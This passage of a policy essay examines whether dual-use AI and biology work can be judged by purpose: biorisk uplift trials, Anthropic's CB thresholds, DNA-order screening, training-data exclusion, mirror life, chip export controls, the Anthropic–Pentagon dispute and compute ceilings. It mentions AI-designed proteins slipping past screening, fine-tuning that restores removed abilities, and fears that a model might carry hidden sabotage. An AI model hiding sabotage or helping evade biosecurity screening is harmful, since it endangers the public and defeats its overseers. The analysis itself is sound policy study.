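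The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily explain. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

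After the trial, the researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The finding of no significant difference is weaker than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They later calculated that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success with AI only about 36 per cent of the time. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Its participants were beginners and its models were well over a year old by December 2026, so it provides little evidence about what a trained team could do with a current model.

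### How Anthropic judges its models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it explains in the Mythos 5.1 system card, its report on the model's pre-release safety tests. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

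Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and Opus 5.5 in September. It has judged, without much confidence, that its Mythos models fall short of CB-2. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was still somewhat uncertain about Mythos 5.1. In November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

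Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but reasonably doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also accepts Anthropic's conclusion, but says that it depends too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts and that one automated test may not have shown everything the model could do. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that an all-or-nothing threshold biases the result, because a company can conclude that its model is below the threshold as long as any evidence is missing. Intermediate levels, set in advance, would require the company to explain why partial evidence did not call for more caution.

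Refusals can also make score comparisons misleading. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky tasks. The newer models are still improving on the tasks they do answer.

These tests measure what a model enables, whatever the developer's motives. The experts would have given Mythos the same score whether Anthropic had built it solely to find vaccines or a defence ministry had built it to design weapons. A high score therefore does not reveal a hostile purpose, and a hostile developer's model may score low only because the developer has not succeeded yet.

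### The evaluator's dilemma

To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to get as much help from it as they can. They turn off the safeguards, ask the most probing questions they can and record where the model succeeds. A government that wanted to know whether AI could speed up its weapons programme would run much the same tests and keep much the same records. A hostile reader could learn from the Massachusetts trial which steps defeated beginners and where the models made mistakes. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 could help capable attackers, it warns the public but also tells a rival how useful a stolen copy might be.

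Testers can offer several kinds of reassurance. By Kydd's reasoning, what matters is whether a weapons team would find them expensive to copy.

Secure handling does not verify that AI work in biology has a benign purpose, because a weapons team would also want locked servers and short access lists. These measures are still worth having because they reduce the risk of a leak.

A study's limited scope is more informative about its purpose. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and split the process into separate tasks, so their participants never carried out the whole sequence. A weapons team that accepted those limits would not learn what it most wanted to know.

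Outside review is probably the best evidence, because it puts the work in front of people who can object. An ethics board approved the trial's protocol, and the researchers publicly registered their main question before the trial began. A panel of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. The panel was not wholly independent, since two of the trial's funders each had a seat on it. One of those funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI companies. Reviewers also see only the work that researchers bring to them.

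*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes more realistic trials, in which people might have three months to complete a difficult task and earn a large reward if they succeed. A control group without AI would show how much the model helped. Such a trial would reveal much more about the danger than a written exam, but it would also look more like a feasibility study for a weapon. Using harmless substitutes makes a test more reassuring but its result less certain.

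Government laboratories have the most difficulty proving that their purpose is benign. If they test models in secret, they can show a rival almost none of this evidence. The United States had the same problem with its secret biodefence projects in 2001.

### A funding ban based on results

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new properties, often to help scientists learn how it might evolve or prepare a vaccine. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for the kinds his administration considered dangerous and ordered a new policy within 120 days. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, more than fourteen months after the order. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first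 explicit prohibition of such work.

The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread or recreating an extinct one. It bars federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of them and could seriously harm society. Scientists who only want to make a vaccine therefore lose their federal funding if their experiment carries that risk. If an outcome is merely possible, an independent board examines the project first.

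Purpose still plays some role. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh a project's value for medical countermeasures against its dangers, and officials can ask for a faster review when research is critical to national security. But scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls under the definition, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists can lose federal funding for up to five years if they answer falsely. An auditor can check the declaration against the experimental plan, which is much easier than examining a motive.

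Critics object mostly to the breadth of the definition. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Of 40 projects officials paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Rules that ignore motive usually cause such problems, though the complaint about tuberculosis is really that officials misjudged the danger.

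The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology instead. This is a reasonable line, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but the file can be sent to a laboratory that receives no American funding. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and a ban would need a new law.

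Implementation was due to begin in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until the agency issues its own requirements. The policy itself is inconsistent about how long agencies have to issue guidance, giving 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

### Checking orders for DNA

Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, so those companies can stop a dangerous design before it is made. Many of the companies belong to an industry group whose members have agreed since 2009 to screen their orders. Software compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the sequence.

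Screening the ordered sequence is an objective test, while checking the customer is an end-use control. Both are needed because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may order exactly the same sequence. As with the verification programmes for cybersecurity users, the customer check works best when the evidence comes from a source other than the customer, such as a university's safety office or a government permit.

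Both checks can fail. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments.

AI design tools create a further problem because they can propose a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested whether screening software catches such proteins. They used AI to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the variants. The software makers then updated their programs, which caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

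The team never made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. The evaluator's dilemma arose again, because a list of designs that slip past the screening would be useful to an attacker. The team placed the sensitive data with an outside body that vets people who ask for it, and delayed publishing to give the software makers time to repair their programs.

American rules on screening are weaker than the technology. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. The executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Even a strict version would have bound only buyers with federal money. Other customers could still go to a company that doesn't screen, or buy a machine to make short pieces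 of DNA in their own laboratory.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Developers of design tools can also limit what a model learns. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a large model of DNA published in 2025. As intended, the model was poor at predicting the sequences of such viruses. This exclusion didn't require asking users why they wanted the model, and outsiders could check it because the training data were public.

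But the Arc Institute also published the weights, so anyone can train the model further. James Black and colleagues did so in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), using sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting other human viruses that it had not been trained on. On a harder test, which involved recognising mutations that help a virus evade immunity, it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training had restored some of the missing ability, but not much of it on the harder test.

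Excluding dangerous training data seems to be harder to undo in general models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for language models of modest size. The models resisted relearning the material even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering did not visibly harm their other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the request, and an AI agent with a search engine could find that information itself.

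Excluding data from training makes a model harder to misuse, especially for people who lack the data or skill to retrain it. It is less of an obstacle to a government laboratory, which may have both. It also hinders honest scientists, since vaccine researchers are among the people who most want a model that works well on human viruses. A developer that gives them a separate version with the data restored has to decide which researchers to trust with it.

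### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would have right-handed proteins and left-handed DNA. Nobody has made one, but RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

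In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists (the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concerns. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might cause a fatal infection before the body responded. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble attacking it. It could feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and engineers could adapt it to use others. The scientists' slides for the National Academies add that countermeasures are feasible but would probably not prevent widespread harm.

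They recommended that nobody create mirror life, whatever their purpose and even with built-in safeguards against escape, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. A biologist curious about the origin of life and a weapons maker would create the same organism, and either could lose control of it. NTI's *Risky Business* points out that accidents happen even in tightly controlled laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion offers little protection here because it permits the curious biologist's work.

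The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some signatories of the warning had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it. This gives the warning extra weight, because people seldom give up a goal of their own for a danger they think remote.

One serious objection is that the danger is a prediction, which nobody can test fully without making the organism. Another is that the danger is a long way off. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary cell from non-living parts. It cites the scientists' estimate that making a mirror organism within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion.

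Researchers who work on mirror-image molecules worry more about how far a ban would extend. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, which could make them good medicines. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a commentary by the Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu on whether work on the molecules should stop as well, and notes the wider dispute over where to draw red lines. The 2024 group wanted the medical work to continue, but some of the tools for making mirror medicines cheaply would also make a mirror cell easier to build. The hardest case is a mirror version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It would remain legal under a ban that covered only finished organisms, but banning the machinery itself would hold back medical work.

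*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who thinks nearly everyone opposes creating a complete mirror organism. The American policy of July 2026 classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. But as of September, no government had banned it by law.

It is unclear whether anyone is trying to create mirror bacteria. The scientists behind the 2024 warning did not believe that anyone was actively pursuing them, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, report that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both could be true, since a laboratory can state a goal years before it does much work toward it.

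Kalra and colleagues want governments to act before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as it does. They advise the United States to commit to never making one, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work openly with China. A secret defensive programme would give China a reason to start its own.

Mirror life meets some of the conditions that seemed to favour category bans on other technologies. Little would be lost by giving it up, because chemists can make mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, and the 2024 recommendation leaves room to reopen the question if the evidence changes. But violations would be hard to detect. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs, and a small laboratory doing this work would be much harder to notice than a nuclear explosion. For now, the ban would depend mainly on capable scientists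 refusing to do the work, and on colleagues and funders noticing if one of them changed their mind.

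## Do export controls and company rules separate civilian from military AI?

A government may be able to control what a foreign laboratory buys even if it cannot see what the laboratory is working on. In AI, the most important purchase is the specialised chips that train and run large models. American companies design most of the best ones, and the United States has spent years trying to keep them from China's armed forces. At first, the US government asked what each Chinese buyer wanted the chips for.

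### From the buyer's purpose to the chip's speed

From 2007, American exporters needed a licence to send certain otherwise unrestricted goods to China if they knew the goods were for a military end use, such as making weapons. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended the rule to military end users, including the armed forces, the police and any company whose work was meant to support military uses. These end-use controls depended on what the exporter knew. A seller that asked sensible questions, was told the goods were for civilian use and saw no warning signs had met its obligations.

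By then China's leaders had made military-civil fusion a national strategy, under which the armed forces, companies and universities are supposed to share technology, staff and facilities. A buyer could therefore be truthful about its plans when it bought the chips and still pass them to the army later. American officials could visit Chinese buyers only with the help of China's commerce ministry, which often delayed the visits.

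Purchasing records suggested that the rules were failing. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET report, identified 97 AI chips in public records of Chinese military purchases. American companies had designed nearly all of them. In *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explained the US government's conclusion. If China's policy was to erase the line between civilian and military buyers, the US could prevent sales to the military only by ending sales to all buyers in China.

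In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992. Exporters therefore needed a licence to sell it to China whether the buyer was a Shanghai hospital or a missile institute.

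Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the department dropped the condition on data transfer speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the 2023 rule kept the licensing requirement for all of China but exempted some chips for consumer applications. The rule was more lenient towards chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres, so officials were again considering purpose. Like the German judges who ruled on hacking tools, they used design and advertising as evidence of it.

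For Chinese buyers, the chip limit applies almost regardless of purpose. The United States imposes it on others, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted the same 150-kiloton limit on their own nuclear explosions. China gets nothing in return for complying with the chip limit, so it has a strong reason to look for ways around it.

### How much fusion is there?

American officials may have taken China's policy too literally. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that fusion was still more a goal than a reality. State-owned arms companies protected their business, and private firms struggled to get the necessary clearances. The United States had also long encouraged its armed forces to buy from commercial technology firms.

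*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from Chinese military bodies and state arms companies in 2023 and 2024. The prominent winners included state-owned companies and established defence institutes, but also many younger firms with no reported state ownership.

This seems to undermine the claim that every Chinese company is an arm of the military. It does less to support the old rules, because an exporter would still have to know which companies supply the military and which of their customers resell chips. The argument for limiting all Chinese buyers is that they are hard to tell apart, and even partial fusion creates that difficulty. But such a limit also restricts companies with no military business.

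### The chip rules in 2026

In January 2026 the United States partly returned to judging buyers. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials now review licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The H200 scores almost 16,000 on the 2022 scale, more than three times the original limit. The exporter must show that the United States has enough supply, have the chips tested there and check its customers.

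According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's technical capabilities. Exporters must also give the government a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places. Nobody can measure a customer's plans as exactly as the laboratory can measure a chip, so the check on users depends on honest answers and good records.

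The rule also covers chips sent outside China. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said that a company still needs a licence for them if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023. Officials reaffirmed it because they had stopped enforcing parts of a broader rule in 2025, and exporters might have thought that this requirement had lapsed too.

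But a Chinese company could still rent chips that someone else owned. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. The rule depends on who rents the computing power and how much. A data centre operator can usually find that out without reading the customer's code, but learns little about whether the customer is training a chatbot or a targeting system.

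### China's draft list

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

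The exemption for online access can serve the stated aim, because a developer that keeps the weights in China can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, but loses that control once a copy is on someone else's computers. The leniency towards open-source models serves that aim less well, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. The draft would also help China keep valuable technology at home, and it is unclear from the wording alone which aim matters more. The Chinese draft permits remote use, which the American rule restricts.

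### Europe's exclusion for military systems

Under Article 2, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The Act's preamble addresses systems that move between military and civilian use. If an army lends software that spots vehicles in drone footage to a rescue service searching for flood survivors, the software comes under the Act, even if the loan lasts only a week, and the rescue service must make sure it complies. If an army buys a commercial transcription program and uses it on intercepted calls, that use falls outside the Act, but the developer must still follow the rules for the product it sells to civilians. A system offered for both military and civilian use from the start is covered.

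Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, says that the EU AI Act excludes defence entirely. This is true of what armies do with AI, but not of a general-purpose product that an army buys. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, so a single civilian customer is enough to defeat it. That makes it easier to police than a test based purely on purpose. EU regulators get no comparable information about the military side.

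### Companies move their own lines

AI companies also wrote rules about military use, and three of them loosened those rules in 2024 and 2025. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons. By December it was working with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones. Anthropic began making exceptions to its rules for selected government customers in 2024. Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

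In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain.

A usage policy can fail completely once a model's weights are public. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said they had broken its terms, but it had no practical way to stop them. The same month, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies.

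### Two restrictions in a contract

By early 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed the Defense Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of the policy is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

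In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would declare the company a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days. That label is meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

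Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed within a week.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down one designation along with the wider bans. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

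As a result, Anthropic cannot supply the Defense Department but can work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Defence contractors may use Claude, but not in their Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several similar rulings since 2018.

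### Who decides which uses are acceptable?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to use a lawful weapon or tool. After the September ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Another argument is practical, since no commander would want to call a company for an exception during an attack. A Pentagon official said that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the department could do this in real time. Writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may refuse the government's business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

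Anthropic replied that it did not want to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking for the rehearing, said the ruling would leave American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

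The government has a strong case that a private company should not direct military operations. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the department writes some of the relevant rules itself, including its directive on autonomous weapons. Companies can likewise rewrite their own limits, as the changes since 2024 show. Neither side's argument requires punishing a supplier that declines to sell, and Lin noted that the department was always free to choose another one.

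Neither side in the dispute could check much. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts or observe how the department used Claude. A monitoring tool on the government version gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It could have learned of a violation only from a leak or from the department.

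The department said it could not trust Anthropic, first warning that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, the government argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new model before using it and had no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage.

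The appeals court was more receptive. Its majority wrote that the department had reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If testers cannot rule out hidden behaviour, almost any supplier could come under the same suspicion. The department therefore judged Anthropic by its public statements and its conduct in negotiations, which are poor evidence of a plan to commit sabotage.

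### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump signed a memorandum that made the government's position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

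The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and says that commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also gave the Defense Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that this update might radically change the American approach. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights. A classified annex was to cover sensitive matters, so outsiders cannot read all the rules or check whether agencies follow them.

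### What each rule verifies

| Rule | What somebody can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| US chip limits | The chip's performance and where the buyer's parent company is based | What the buyer does with it |
| US rule on remote access | Who rents the computing power, and how much | What they compute |
| China's draft controls | Whether a listed technology leaves the country | How foreign customers use it |
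| EU military exclusion | Whether the system also has civilian customers or uses | Everything on the military side |
| Company policy on its own servers | The customer's identity and, usually, their requests | What they do with the answers |
| Company policy on a classified network | The wording of the contract | Whether the customer keeps to it |
| June memorandum | Whether a supplier can block or alter a system | How agencies use it |

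Officials can verify the most under chip export controls because a chip is a physical object whose speed can be measured. But they check the buyer and the product, not how the chips are used. AI deployment is hardest to observe on classified networks, where the military stakes are highest.

### What a rival could infer

When the same American model serves banks and the armed forces, the safest inference for an analyst in Beijing is that the military has, or soon will have, roughly the same AI capabilities as the public. The June memorandum orders agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Blacklisting a company does not change this much. The District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, weeks after the government had called the company a risk.

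Contracts reveal much less about intent. A government that wanted AI only for logistics could demand "all lawful uses" to avoid arguments with suppliers, and one that wanted autonomous weapons could demand the same to keep its options open. The phrase should therefore barely change an analyst's estimate of what the government wants.

Anthropic's refusal is more informative because it was expensive. The company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a firm that was only posing would have been reluctant to risk that. But the refusal is evidence of the company's intent, not the state's. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Constantin. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was also introducing frontier models tuned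 for military use. A rival state would be unwise to feel reassured by one supplier's restrictions when the Pentagon can use other suppliers.

The analyst could not settle the matter by inspecting the model either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that no comparable measurement exists for AI, and that methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

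Because of China's military-civil fusion, American officials concluded that they could not trust any Chinese buyer's civilian label. China could apply the same reasoning to American AI companies, since several sell to the Pentagon and OpenAI also supplies NATO. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, classed Mythos among "cyber weapons", although Anthropic had released it to defenders. A Fudan University institute in Shanghai titled its analysis of the June memorandum *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

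The American and Chinese systems do differ, since an American company publicly refused its government and won in one court, which a Chinese company could hardly do. But a rival learns more from this about the freedom of American companies than about what the American military will do with the models it already has.

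## Could dangerous AI capabilities be limited whatever their purpose?

Negotiators could not tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a weapon test, so they first capped both at 150 kilotons and later banned both. Legislators and researchers have similarly proposed capping the computing power used to build an AI model and banning some kinds of AI.

### A ceiling on computing power

The limit usually proposed is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A limit of 10^26 operations would apply equally to a drug company and a defence ministry, so neither would gain anything by calling its model civilian. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start, and they need chips that officials can count. Governments have so far used compute thresholds only to trigger other duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose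 model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must do extra testing and reporting.

Compute is a weaker proxy for danger than explosive yield because compute is only an input to an AI system, while yield directly measures a weapon's effect. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy whoever designed the device and whenever it is detonated. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute ceiling would allow increasingly capable systems over time.

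*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. The American reporting rule of 2023, since rescinded, had a threshold of 10^26 operations and would have missed most of these models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability.

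Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose this rate continues and governments fix a ceiling of 10^26 operations in December 2026. Suppose also that a developer trains for 100 days on Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second.

| December | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model of 2026 | H100 chips needed | What a run at the ceiling is worth, in 2026 operations |
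|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

Three years after governments set the ceiling, a developer who obeys it can build a model that would have taken 216 times the permitted compute at the start. A developer who wants only to match the 2026 model needs, by then, about 17 ordinary eight-chip servers, which would fit in a small room. To hold capability steady, governments would have to halve the ceiling roughly every four and a half months.

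The estimate of sixfold annual gains is uncertain, and the result is sensitive to it. If efficiency only triples each year, the developer still needs about 1,100 chips in 2029. Some improvements may work only in very large models, and a ceiling might slow progress by preventing the big experiments in which researchers discover better methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But even threefold annual gains would make a fixed ceiling obsolete within a few years. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that algorithms account for around 60 or 80 per cent of overall AI progress. If so, a compute ceiling would directly limit only the smaller part.

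backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figure bad news for most proposed international agreements, because they rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic discoveries public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models and perhaps not the strongest. Nesov guessed that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods might now do the same job with a third of that. On those guesses a ceiling would still restrain a developer at the frontier for a while. Another commenter drew what seems the right conclusion, that a pause enforced through compute could not last as long as its designers had assumed.

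### Measuring something closer to the danger

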